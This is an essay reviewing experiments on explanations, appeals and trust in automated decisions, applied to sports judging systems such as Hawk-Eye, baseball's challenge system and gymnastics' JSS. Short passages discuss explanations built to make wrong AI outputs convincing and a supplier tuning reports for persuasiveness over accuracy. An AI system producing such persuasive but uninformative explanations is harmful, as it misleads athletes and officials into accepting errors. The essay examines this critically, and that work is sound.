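Explanations had a large effect on informational fairness, accounting for 22% of the variation that the other factors didn't explain (partial eta squared = 0.22). They had much less effect on procedural fairness. Of its seven components, explanations seemed to affect only the impression that the bank treated applicants consistently.

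The effect on informational fairness is less impressive than it looks because of how researchers measure it. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), participants judged whether the system "explains decision-making procedures thoroughly", and Yurrita and colleagues also asked about thoroughness. People who have just read an explanation will agree more than people who haven't, so a higher rating partly shows that they noticed the explanation.

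Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues had earlier tested how people respond to different amounts of explanation from a lender. According to Yurrita and colleagues, people who saw only which factors the lender used felt no better informed than people who received no further explanation. More detailed explanations made people feel better informed, but also led them to question how the lender used those factors. Similarly, a report that lists every deduction may satisfy a gymnast that nobody is hiding anything, but also show her a deduction she considers absurd.

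The chance to appeal increased procedural fairness more than explanations did (partial eta squared = 0.14). The effect was similar whether Kim could ask for a second look with new information or have a different person make a new decision. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. A one-point increase in procedural fairness was associated with an increase of 0.87 in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness.

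This suggests a federation would gain more from a good appeals process than from a more detailed report. But even with an appeal, people thought Kim had little chance to be heard. On a scale from −3 to 3, their rating rose from −1.84 to −0.81 or −0.65, depending on the type of appeal.

The appeal improved procedural fairness about as much without an explanation as with one. This seems to conflict with the argument that people need reasons to contest a ruling, but the participants only read that Kim could appeal and never had to write an appeal themselves. A gymnast who had one minute to identify the mistake in her score would presumably value the reasons more.

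The kind of explanation matters less than one might expect. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed people fictional cases in which an algorithm had, for example, refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. They tested four styles of explanation:

- how much each factor counted for or against the person
- how much a factor would have to change to reverse the decision
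- a similar person from the system's records
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or other group

In an online experiment, 325 people each rated 12 cases with one of four styles of explanation, or with none. The style generally made no significant difference to whether people thought the decision was fair, apart from small effects such as one for loans. The reported tests appear to compare only the four styles with each other, so they don't show whether any style was better than no explanation.

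When another 65 people saw all four styles for the same applicant, the differences were clear. Comparisons with a similar person did worst, and consistently worse than explanations of what would have changed the result. A gymnast might likewise prefer being told that her hold would have counted at 44° to being told that a similar gymnast also got no credit. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing the same style get used to it and pay more attention to the case. Athletes who receive the same report all season may do the same.

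Explanations can also reveal something people object to. In interviews with 19 people, one participant complained that a decision was "reducing a human being to a percentage". A diver might say the same of Okamoto and Parmar's system if she learned her marks were percentiles.

In most of these cases, the participants had nothing at stake, but in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), 71 people in 23 groups used an algorithm to divide food they could take home. Each person entered their preferences, saw the result and rated its fairness. The researchers then explained the algorithm's rules and showed everyone a table of what each person had wanted and received. Finally, the group could change the allocation.

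Explaining the rules did not by itself make the result seem fairer. The table made it seem fairer to some people and less fair to others, plausibly because it could show that someone else had done better. The chance to change the allocation improved perceived fairness overall. Every group went through the steps in the same order, so some of that improvement may have come from talking for longer. The improvement also depended on cooperation. Finalists can't agree among themselves to share out the medals differently, so the closest equivalent in sport is an inquiry.

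### A bad result outweighs transparency

People's views of a decision depend heavily on whether it favours them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured this with 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The workers believed an algorithm had examined their work history to decide whether they qualified for "Master" status, which gives access to better-paid tasks. In fact, the researchers passed or failed them at random.

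On a scale from 1 to 7, workers who failed rated the process 1.04 points less fair than those who passed (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26). The difference appeared even among people who had expected to fail. Some workers also saw a table showing that the algorithm was biased, with error rates such as 0.7% for white workers and 6.4% for Asian workers. Seeing the table lowered their ratings by only about 0.4 points, less than half the effect of failing.

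Transparency didn't compensate for a bad result. Some workers read that the organisation published the factors it used, how it built the algorithm and how accurate it was, while others read that it published nothing. The first group rated the process 0.15 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (standard error 0.114, 95% confidence interval about −0.38 to +0.07). Even at the top of the interval, transparency would offset only about a fifteenth of the effect of failing.

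Transparency made more difference when it revealed something bad. Among workers who passed, it lowered ratings by about 0.43 points if the error rates were unequal and barely changed them if the rates were equal. The lower ratings were arguably a success, since people should think less of a biased system, though someone who only wanted acceptance would see them as a reason to publish less.

However, none of the workers learned why they personally had failed. They saw only a statement that the published information existed, so the experiment doesn't show that a gymnast would be unaffected by a picture of her body 50° from horizontal. Experiments by Binns and colleagues and by Yurrita and colleagues did test individual reasons, but only with people who had received unfavourable decisions, so they can't show how the effect of a reason compares with the effect of a favourable decision.

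Reasons may matter most to people who get a bad outcome. Binns and colleagues cite research on human decisions in which people cared more about the procedure when the outcome was bad. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of transparency was about 0.11 points larger for people who failed than for people who passed, with a standard error of 0.22. This is not evidence of an extra benefit for people who failed, but one of up to about half a point is still possible.

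Surveys of athletes are also easy to misread because athletes tend to consider scores fairer when they do well. If a federation introduces explanations at an event where its gymnasts do unusually well, and they then rate the scores as fairer, their results may account for the whole improvement. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the federation would need to compare gymnasts with similar results or randomly choose who receives an explanation.

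### Officials who rely on the machine

An athlete can usually do little about a score, but an official can follow or overrule the machine's advice. The most important question for officials is therefore whether explanations help them decide correctly more often.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) note that explanations had improved people's decisions in earlier experiments only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the two working together. In that situation, anything that persuades people to defer will help. They therefore tested participants on three sets of tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants themselves. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations didn't improve their results. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

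Suppose a machine rules on whether 100 jumps were under-rotated and gets 80 right. Without explanations, an official follows 76 of the correct rulings and overrules 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 86 correct decisions. With explanations, she follows 79 of the correct rulings but overrules only 7 of the wrong ones. She still makes 86 correct decisions, but she agrees with the machine 92 times instead of 86, so a federation that tracked only agreement would conclude that the explanations had improved her decisions.

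Letting officials see exactly how a model works may not help them catch more of its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) varied how many factors a model used and whether people could see its internal workings. People could best predict the output of a simple model whose workings they could see. But seeing the workings didn't make them follow the model more when that would have helped, and it made them worse at noticing large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

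Detailed explanations on a judge's screen could make software errors harder to notice. Okamoto and Parmar's diving report, for example, gives a measurement for each of nine aspects. An official reading all nine under time pressure might miss that the software had misplaced the diver's knee.

People don't necessarily make better decisions when a system seems fairer. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) studied explanations that identify which features influenced an AI's recommendation. The explanations changed how fair people thought the AI was, and these perceptions were related to how often they followed its recommendations. But the explanations didn't help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

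These experiments don't rule out that some explanations are useful. An official can check a freeze-frame of a landing in a second or two, without working through the model's calculation. If the line drawn on the frame doesn't match the skater's blade, the official has a reason to reject the ruling. This kind of explanation should help when checking it is easier than making the original judgement. A freeze-frame would be less useful for a choreography mark, because no single frame could show whether the mark was right.

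### Reasons that contain no information

An explanation can increase trust even when it tells people nothing. In one experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the person said only that they had to make copies, which is true of everyone using a photocopier.

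Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran a similar test with an app that recommended meals. They asked 30 people, in three equal groups, to plan a diet for an imaginary mother. She disliked salad, but the app recommended one for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third was told how the app used the details and how certain it was.

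| Number of people out of 10 | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt they understood the algorithm after an empty explanation than after a real one. With ten people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance, and even the difference between none and four salads isn't conclusive. All the participants had a background in IT, and the meal plan had no consequences for them. Still, it is striking that people with technical training responded so well to empty explanations.

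*When AI Persuades* (2026) found a similar problem with explanations designed to make incorrect AI outputs convincing. Participants' trust remained almost as high as with honest explanations. Most based their trust on the explanation rather than on the facts or their opinion of the AI.

However, bad explanations don't always persuade people to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to decide whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw AI predictions with plausible explanations that didn't reflect how the AI had reached its answer. Fewer people followed the AI in this group than in the group that saw no explanation, and participants tended to prefer their own intuition.

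Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, also found that poor explanations can reduce confidence in a system. Their participants watched a system classify images and underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a person. In sport, a confusing heat map could make officials distrust an accurate automated judge.

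The results may conflict because people can more easily reject a bad explanation when they have their own view of the answer. Most people have an opinion about a song or can see what is in a picture, but few can calculate whether a meal plan is right. If this explains the conflict, a coach who has watched thousands of dives should be harder to fool than a spectator, though even the coach may be unable to check a claim that a knee bent by 8° for a tenth of a second.

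### From loan applicants to athletes

Most of the evidence comes from people who differ from athletes in important ways. They were often online workers, they usually made or received only one set of decisions, and many judged decisions about somebody else. Yurrita and colleagues found no sign that explanations mattered more for a house loan than for a holiday loan, but both loans were for another person, Kim, rather than for the participants. René Kizilcec's experiment with students' grades is closer to sport because the students were graded on their own work.

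Athletes know much more about the decision than loan applicants do. Applicants are usually unfamiliar with a bank's criteria, so they learn something new from almost any explanation. A gymnast already knows the Code of Points and felt whether her landing was steady. She may learn less from a general account of the rules, but she can check a specific reason against her own experience. Explanations should therefore help athletes spot errors more than they help loan applicants, which may well make athletes less likely to accept their scores. Some of Matsuyama and colleagues' skaters did use the marks to dispute the system's judgments.

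The stakes are also higher in sport. Wang and colleagues found a difference of a whole point when the outcome was a qualification for online work, and losing a medal after years of training would probably matter more. Athletes also see their rivals' scores, and Binns and colleagues cite research showing that people pay more attention to other people's outcomes than to information about the procedure. A gymnast who finishes 0.1 behind a rival will want to know why the rival didn't get the same 0.1 deduction, which a report on her own routine can't explain.

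The evidence is more encouraging for human decisions with serious consequences. Lee and colleagues cite studies of layoffs in which explaining how managers had made the decisions significantly increased perceived fairness. But they note that taking the time to explain can be a sign of respect. A printed list of deductions may not have that effect, even if it contains the same information as a conversation with a judge.

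Trust may also depend on who built the system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers had made it, not a profit-seeking company. An automated judge from a commercial supplier would lack that advantage, and a better explanation of its scores might not make up for it.

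The gymnasts in Mazurova and colleagues' interviews asked for explanations, but athletes can reasonably want the reasons for a score and be no more willing to accept it once they have them. Binns and colleagues mention a news recommendation system whose users said they wanted explanations but opened no more articles when they received them. These experiments also rarely last long enough to test how explanations affect algorithm aversion, people's tendency to lose confidence in a machine after seeing it make a mistake.

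### Why acceptance is a poor goal

People have to accept results eventually for a competition to end. If an automated judge is very accurate, one could argue that a soothing but empty explanation does little harm, and that it would spare athletes some frustration and officials some pointless inquiries. Eiband and colleagues themselves suggest that an empty explanation might be a useful placeholder while a new system collects the information for a real one.

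The same reassuring sentence would also accompany wrong scores. If people accept true and false reasons equally often, their acceptance isn't evidence that a score is correct. The supplier would also have an incentive to make its reports persuasive. If it tried several versions of a report and kept the one that led to the fewest complaints, it might end up with the most persuasive version instead of the most informative one, even if nobody intended to deceive the athletes.

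A better test would count challenges to correct and incorrect rulings separately. Suppose officials at a training camp show gymnasts 100 rulings on their own routines, 20 of them deliberately wrong. The invented figures below show how the most accepted explanation could be the worst.

| Explanation | Wrong rulings challenged (of 20) | Correct rulings challenged (of 80) | Total accepted | Wrong rulings accepted |
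|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 16 | 76 | 12 |
| Informative | 15 | 4 | 81 | 5 |
| Persuasive but empty | 2 | 4 | 94 | 18 |

In this example, the empty explanation produces the highest acceptance but leaves 18 errors uncorrected. The informative one leads to 19 challenges instead of 6, but most of them are justified.

Eiband and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation in experiments like this, because comparing a real explanation with none can't show whether its content made the difference. A federation could run the same test before it buys a system. If gymnasts who read "the system applied the Code of Points to your routine" catch as many errors as those who read the full report, the full report isn't helping them contest their scores.

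## What disagreement with human judges does to trust

People have little reason to examine an automated score that matches what they expected. When a score is surprising, an athlete compares it with her own view of her performance, while an official compares it with a mark that she or a colleague has given and may have to change.

### When a grade is lower than expected

Students in a large university class once noticed that some teaching assistants graded homework more harshly than others. The instructor reassured them by promising to correct the grades statistically, but they were upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the adjusted grades. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports an experiment based on this episode, with 103 people taking an online course.

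Each learner wrote an essay and graded it, and several classmates graded it too. An algorithm combined the classmates' grades, adjusting for how harsh and how accurate each grader was. Kizilcec treated the learner's own grade as the grade she expected, and counted the combined grade as disappointing if it was more than two points lower.

Kizilcec randomly assigned the learners to three versions of the page that announced the result. One group of 39 saw the grade and a sentence saying it came from their peers. Another 34 read that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for the graders' bias and accuracy. The remaining 30 read the same explanation and also saw each classmate's original grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

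On the same page, learners rated how well they understood the calculation, how fair and accurate the process was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade them fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

| What the learner saw | Trust after a disappointing grade | Trust after other grades |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
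| Grade, procedure and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When learners saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system over a point less than the others. Explaining the procedure closed this gap, but showing the individual grades reopened it. Among learners who got roughly the grade they expected, the amount of information made no clear difference to trust.

Kizilcec offers two reasons why the extra detail might have hurt. It may have confused people, since learners felt they understood the system better with the moderate explanation than with the full one. Or it may have drawn their attention away from the fair procedure and back to the bad result. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes research that gives the first reason some support. People relied less on an algorithm after seeing more elaborate information about its performance, apparently because the information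 took more effort to process. But divers and skaters are used to seeing individual judges' marks, so I expect confusion to matter less for them than resentment of a particular low mark.

The experiment was small, and the reported statistics imply that only about 15 people saw the individual grades after a disappointing result. Kizilcec's analysis supports the claim that the effect of disappointment depended on the information learners received (p = 0.035), but it doesn't directly compare disappointed learners who read about the procedure with those who saw only a grade. If about half of each group was disappointed, the 0.70 difference between these two sets of disappointed learners has a standard error of about 0.39, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 1.5.

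The moderate explanation also contained nothing about learners' own essays, and it would have been just as reassuring next to a wrong grade. The full version let learners see whether one harsh classmate had pulled their grade down. It produced the least trust among disappointed learners but may have been the most useful to someone deciding whether to complain. Kizilcec didn't test whether learners could tell accurate grades from inaccurate ones.

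A newer experiment suggests that general information about a grader can improve its reputation without making people want to use it. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) gave programming students exercises that a language model graded. They told 81 students how the grader worked, how many real answers they had tested it on and how accurate it had been. They told another 74 only that an AI was grading them.

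On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 and the others at 0.59 (p = 0.027), but the informed students were no more willing to let it grade them on a test. Their higher rating is unsurprising, since the researchers had told them that the grader was about as accurate as a person. Orgill and colleagues didn't analyze students who received disappointing grades separately, and the exercise carried only a little extra credit, so this isn't a replication of Kizilcec's experiment.

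They also describe an earlier experiment with deliberate grading errors, in which students were less likely to notice when the grader wrongly accepted their answer than when it wrongly rejected it. Athletes may behave similarly. If so, a federation that relied on their complaints to find errors would hear mostly about scores that were too low.

### How far an official moves

An official who sees the machine contradict her mark can keep the mark, adopt the machine's score or settle somewhere in between. Researchers measure how far she moves by calculating her weight on advice:

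weight on advice = (final − first)/(advice − first).

Suppose a gymnastics judge first gives 8.0 for execution, sees that the machine gives 7.0, and settles on 7.6. She has moved 0.4 of the way to the machine's score, since (7.6 − 8.0)/(7.0 − 8.0) = 0.4. This fraction is the weight she gave the machine's score, which is 0 if she ignores it and 1 if she adopts it. If the machine's score equals her first score, the formula divides by zero, so it can only describe disagreements.

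The best weight for a judge to give the machine's score depends on how accurate each of them is. If their errors are independent and average zero, the weight should be σ_J²/(σ_J² + σ_M²), where σ_J and σ_M are the standard deviations of the judge's and the machine's errors. If their errors are equally large, the weight is 0.5, so the judge should move her score halfway to the machine's. If her errors are typically twice as large as the machine's, the weight is 0.8. The formula no longer holds if the judge and the machine share errors, as they may when developers have trained the machine on panels' marks.

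People generally adjust their estimates too little when they see someone else's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite research in which people moved 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate, although moving halfway would have been more accurate on average.

### Rejecting a machine that errs

The best-known evidence that people judge machines more harshly than humans comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants. People predicted how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and a statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. In four of the studies, participants first saw how the model's forecasts compared with the true answers, how their own or another person's did, both, or neither. They then chose whether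 to bet on the model or the person.

The model was more accurate than people in every study. In the student task, people's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's, and in the airline task it was nearly twice as large. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. In the first study, seeing how the model performed, without making any forecasts of their own, reduced people's average confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. People who saw their own larger errors didn't become significantly less confident in themselves.

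Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had watched the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen it perform, although the difference wasn't statistically significant in one of the four comparisons. Publishing a machine's good error record may therefore not be enough to persuade officials to use it.

These participants saw the true answers, whereas a judge normally sees only that the machine disagrees with her. If she assumes her own mark is correct, she will count every disagreement as a machine error and could lose confidence even in a perfectly accurate machine.

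Letting people adjust a model's forecasts slightly can increase their trust in it. In a second paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people were more willing to bet on an imperfect model when they could move a student's predicted rank up or down by a few points. People who could adjust the forecasts were also less likely to lose confidence in the model after seeing its results, but in many cases their adjustments made the forecasts worse.

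A federation could copy this by letting judges change the machine's execution score by up to 0.1. Judges might accept the machine more readily, but in a close final that tenth could decide a medal, and the judges would then have to justify how they used it.

### Preferring a machine that hasn't erred yet

Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45 in their second guess, compared with 0.30 for people who thought it came from other participants. The pattern was similar when people predicted the popularity of songs and whether somebody would find a possible date attractive. Decision-making researchers had expected people to prefer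 human advice on the dating question.

People were less likely to choose the algorithm when the alternative was their own judgement. When they decided whose estimate would determine a bonus, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

Experts were even more resistant to advice. Logg and colleagues gave four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. An experienced gymnastics judge is probably more like these professionals than like someone guessing a stranger's weight.

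The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen neither forecaster perform preferred the model or were about evenly split. Many people start out willing to trust an algorithm and become less willing once they see it err.

Whether people prefer AI or humans also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 163 studies covering 82,078 participants. People moderately preferred humans in most situations (d = −0.50, where d is the difference in standard deviations). They slightly preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they considered it more capable than humans and didn't think the decision needed to account for someone's individual circumstances. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI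 for fraud detection but resist it for therapy and job interviews.

This would explain why people accept a machine's measurement of a jump's rotation but object to its mark for choreography, where they want a judge to recognise what is distinctive about the performance. It also fits the effect of errors, because a machine looks less capable after people see it make a mistake.

But another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found a smaller average aversion to AI among consumers (d = −0.21). They argue that resistance to AI is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

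Officials' concern for their reputations may also affect whether they agree with a machine. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, uses a mathematical model to show that less skilled workers may override an algorithm even when they would do better to follow it, because following it could reveal that they have nothing to add. A judge who always confirmed the machine's score might similarly worry that her federation would stop sending her to competitions. But if the federation judged her accuracy against the machine's scores, she would protect her reputation by agreeing with it.

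### How tennis umpires changed their calls

Tennis offers unusually good evidence of how officials respond when a machine can overrule them. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye decide it in front of the crowd. Officials still made the first call without seeing Hawk-Eye's answer. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) reconstructed those first calls in 109 men's matches from before players could challenge and 589 from after. Hawk-Eye already recorded where the ball landed in the earlier matches, so they could check both sets of calls against the same standard.

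Once players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were avoiding the more awkward mistake of calling a ball out when it was in. That call stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye shows it was wrong, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which may start another argument. If a ball called in is shown to be out, the challenger usually wins the point.

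During a match, officials also became more likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and less likely after it overturned an "in" call. The response was stronger after a mistaken "out" call, which fits the same explanation.

The table gives the unadjusted number of mistakes per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of the line.

| | Wrongly called in | Wrongly called out | Total |
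|---|---|---|---|
| Without challenges | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| With challenges, first call | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| With challenges, after corrections | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

Fewer wrong calls stood, mainly because Hawk-Eye corrected some of them. It is less clear whether the officials themselves became more accurate. Their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges after adjusting for differences between matches, but the standard error was 0.8, so the drop could be due to chance. There was no sign that they became careless by relying on the machine to catch their mistakes. However, on serves within 20 mm of the line, their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from a baseline of about 32%.

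The study was not a randomised experiment. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the shift towards "in" calls was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also treat Hawk-Eye as correct. If close balls are spread evenly and Hawk-Eye's errors have the 4.5 mm standard deviation that Collins and Evans calculated, it would place about 9% of balls that land within 20 mm of the line on the wrong side. But these errors would affect both periods, so they can't easily explain why the officials' calls changed.

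### Baseball's moving strike zone

Major League Baseball introduced a similar challenge system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate, and a ball if it didn't. Players can challenge the call, and a camera system then makes the final decision. The league's fans seem to like this kind of compromise. In a 2024 survey reported by *Inside Baseball* (2026), 47% preferred challenges, 30% preferred human umpires and 23% preferred full automation.

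Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed more than four million calls from 2015 to 2026. They separately estimated where umpires drew the edge of the zone and how sharply their calls changed from balls to strikes around it, which reflects how well umpires tell close pitches apart. In 2026, the edge moved towards the machine's zone by more than the trend in earlier seasons predicted, but the sharpness improved only about as much as the trend predicted.

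This led umpires to wrongly call fewer strikes on pitches outside the machine's zone, but not necessarily fewer balls on pitches inside it. For close changeups, a slower type of pitch, the share of pitches outside the zone called strikes fell from 40.8% to 20.2%, while the share inside the zone called balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%. For the most direct type of fastball, the first error rate fell from 41.9% to 25.0%, and the second barely changed.

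Umpires also responded to individual corrections. After the machine overturned a call that had made the zone too small, they enlarged the zone at that edge for the rest of the game. There was weaker evidence that they shrank it after a call that had made it too large. By the start of the umpire's next game, Lee and colleagues could detect neither adjustment, though they can't rule out a small one.

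Officials can become fairer when their calls move closer to the machine's. Before 2026, umpires generally gave a smaller strike zone to batters who had often been selected as All-Stars, which helped those batters. The difference between their zone and other batters' narrowed in 2026. The researchers can't say how much of any change came from the threat of being overruled, because the league introduced a new definition of the zone at the same time.

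The league had also calibrated the machine's strike zone to match umpires' established practice more closely. Lee and colleagues recount that early versions followed the rulebook's three-dimensional zone more closely, and that players found the calls unfamiliar. The league then switched to a flat zone. When umpires and the machine now agree, both may be applying a standard that differs from the written rule.

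### When agreement stops being evidence

A panel's scores can move closer to an automated judge's without either becoming more accurate, so a federation can't show that its automated judge works just by reporting that the panel increasingly agrees with it. Suppose a judge's first marks differ from the machine's by 0.5 on average. If she sees the machine's scores and gives them a weight of 0.4, her final marks will differ by only 0.3.

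Judges may defer to the machine partly because doing so protects them from blame. Almog and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in which a lenient recommendation changed what judges did, even though the information about risk stayed the same. Similarly, a gymnastics judge who gives the same score as the machine can blame it if a coach complains.

The problem becomes worse if developers retrain the machine on the new marks. Suppose the machine scores tall gymnasts 0.2 too low, and the judges, whose first marks are fair, give its score a weight of 0.4 in their final marks, which will then be 0.08 too low. A model trained on those marks will have a bias of 0.08, and another round would reduce it to about 0.03. The bias fades only because the judges' first marks remain independent. If the judges come to see the machine's scores for tall gymnasts as normal, their first marks will be biased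 too, and retraining may never remove the bias.

Recording each judge's mark before she sees the machine's score helps, but it doesn't guarantee independence. The tennis and baseball umpires made their first calls without seeing the machine's answer, yet those calls still changed once the machines were in use. For a cleaner comparison, a federation could keep a set of performances that a panel marked before the machine was introduced, or ask judges who have never worked with it to mark new ones.

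It could also test judges in training, as it could gymnasts, by showing them some machine scores that are deliberately wrong. Judges who give an average weight of 0.6 to correct scores and 0.1 to wrong ones are using their own judgement. If they give 0.4 to both, their agreement with the machine is little evidence that it is right.

### What a disagreement can tell us

Suppose a performance deserves a score of q. The judge's mark is J = q + e_J and the machine's is M = q + e_M, where e_J and e_M are their errors. The difference is

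M − J = e_M − e_J.

Neither the size nor the direction of a disagreement between a machine and a judge shows who was wrong, because subtracting one score from the other cancels out the deserved score. If the machine's score is 0.3 below the judge's, the machine could be 0.3 too low, the judge could be 0.3 too high, or both could have made errors that produce the same gap.

Knowing how accurate an official and a machine usually are helps only partly in deciding which to trust when they disagree. Suppose the official gets 90% of rulings on jump rotation right, the machine gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 rulings, they would disagree about 140 times, with the machine right in 95 of those cases and the official in 45. The machine would therefore be wrong in about a third of the disagreements despite having half the official's error rate, and always using its ruling would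 replace 45 correct rulings with wrong ones. Both would be wrong in about five other rulings, which nobody would notice because they agreed.

A machine trained on panels' marks would probably share more of the officials' mistakes, so there would be more of these hidden errors. Its developers, using the usual accuracy tests, would normally count any difference from the panel as a machine error. This is often reasonable, but if one panel was unusually generous, a model trained on hundreds of panels might give a fairer score than that panel.

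A federation that buys a machine to correct its panels, for example by measuring rotation, gains nothing if the machine always agrees with the officials. But if disagreement is expected, the supplier could describe any of the machine's mistakes as a correction. Disagreements therefore have to be checked against evidence from outside both the machine and the original panel, such as slow-motion footage from another camera. Even then the answer may not be clear. The taekwondo experts called seven of nine disagreements controversial.

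Camera footage can't determine the right artistic mark. A second panel could show whether the first panel's marks were unusual, but not whether judges as a group undervalue a certain style. If a machine scores that style higher, the federation has to decide whether it wants the style to earn more points.

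## What happened when sports put a machine beside the panel

Under the challenge systems in baseball and some tennis tournaments, officials make their call first, and the machine corrects it only if a player objects. Gymnastics has gradually involved a machine more directly in scoring, through the Judging Support System (JSS) that Fujitsu developed with FIG (now called World Gymnastics). After the World Championships in Rotterdam in October 2026, coaches blamed the system for vault rulings they considered too harsh. It is still unclear whether the software, the judges or the rules were responsible.

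### From cameras to an element

JSS films the gymnast with several cameras at once, each from a different direction. A neural network finds the shoulders, hips, knees and other joints in each image. A single image only places a joint somewhere along a line from the camera, so the software puts the joint where the lines from several cameras come closest to crossing. It then fits a jointed model of a human body to these points, which rules out impossible results such as a thigh that changes length during a somersault. Early versions measured depth with laser scanners instead of calculating it from camera images.

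The software can calculate the angle at any joint of this model. If a is the line from the hip to the shoulder and b is the line from the hip to the knee, the angle θ between them is given by

cos θ = (a · b)/(|a||b|).

The angle at the hip is 180° when the body is straight. If the shoulder is 50 cm directly above the hip, and the knee is 35 cm below it and 20 cm in front, the angle is about 150°, a bend of 30°. Small errors in position have a noticeable effect. Placing the hip 2 cm too far back on a perfectly straight gymnast of the same size would produce a false bend of about 5°.

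The software tracks the angles, turns and hand contacts throughout the routine and matches them to the elements in the Code of Points. It can then check whether an element meets the conditions for credit. Judges can view a three-dimensional figure from the front, the side or above, with the relevant angles marked. Like Hawk-Eye's replay, the figure is a reconstruction, so judges also need the original video.

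### Writing rules that software can apply

The Code often leaves judges to decide whether a gymnast performed an element, but software needs more exact criteria. In FIG's *MAG NLT#02* (2025), a newsletter for coaches and judges, the men's technical committee calls written recognition criteria a fundamental part of developing JSS. The table gives three examples from that newsletter and one, the V-sit, from *MAG NLT#01* (2025), published a month earlier.

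| Element | What counts | Limit | If the gymnast misses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winkler (release move, horizontal bar) | Bend of the body during the release | At most 45° | 0.5 deduction and no difficulty value |
| Russian giant (swing, horizontal bar) | Angle between the horizontal and a line from the shoulders to the base of the spine, when the shoulders are above the hands | At most 60° | Counts as a different kind of giant swing |
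| Gatson-style hop (parallel bars) | Turn completed before the first hand regrasps | At least three quarters | Counts one difficulty letter lower |
| V-sit | Distance of the legs from vertical | At most 30° | No difficulty value |

Human judges also apply these limits, so a gymnast can train for them whether or not a machine will be used. Aerial skiers don't have that certainty because their sport specifies "approximately 45°".

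Exact limits also mean that a small measurement error can change a score substantially. In a Winkler, a gymnast loses 0.3 for a bend of 45°, but 0.5 and the whole difficulty value for a bend of 46°. If the element is worth 0.5, that one degree lowers his score by 0.7, unless he has another element to take its place among the eight that count. An error of 2 cm in locating the hip could easily make the difference.

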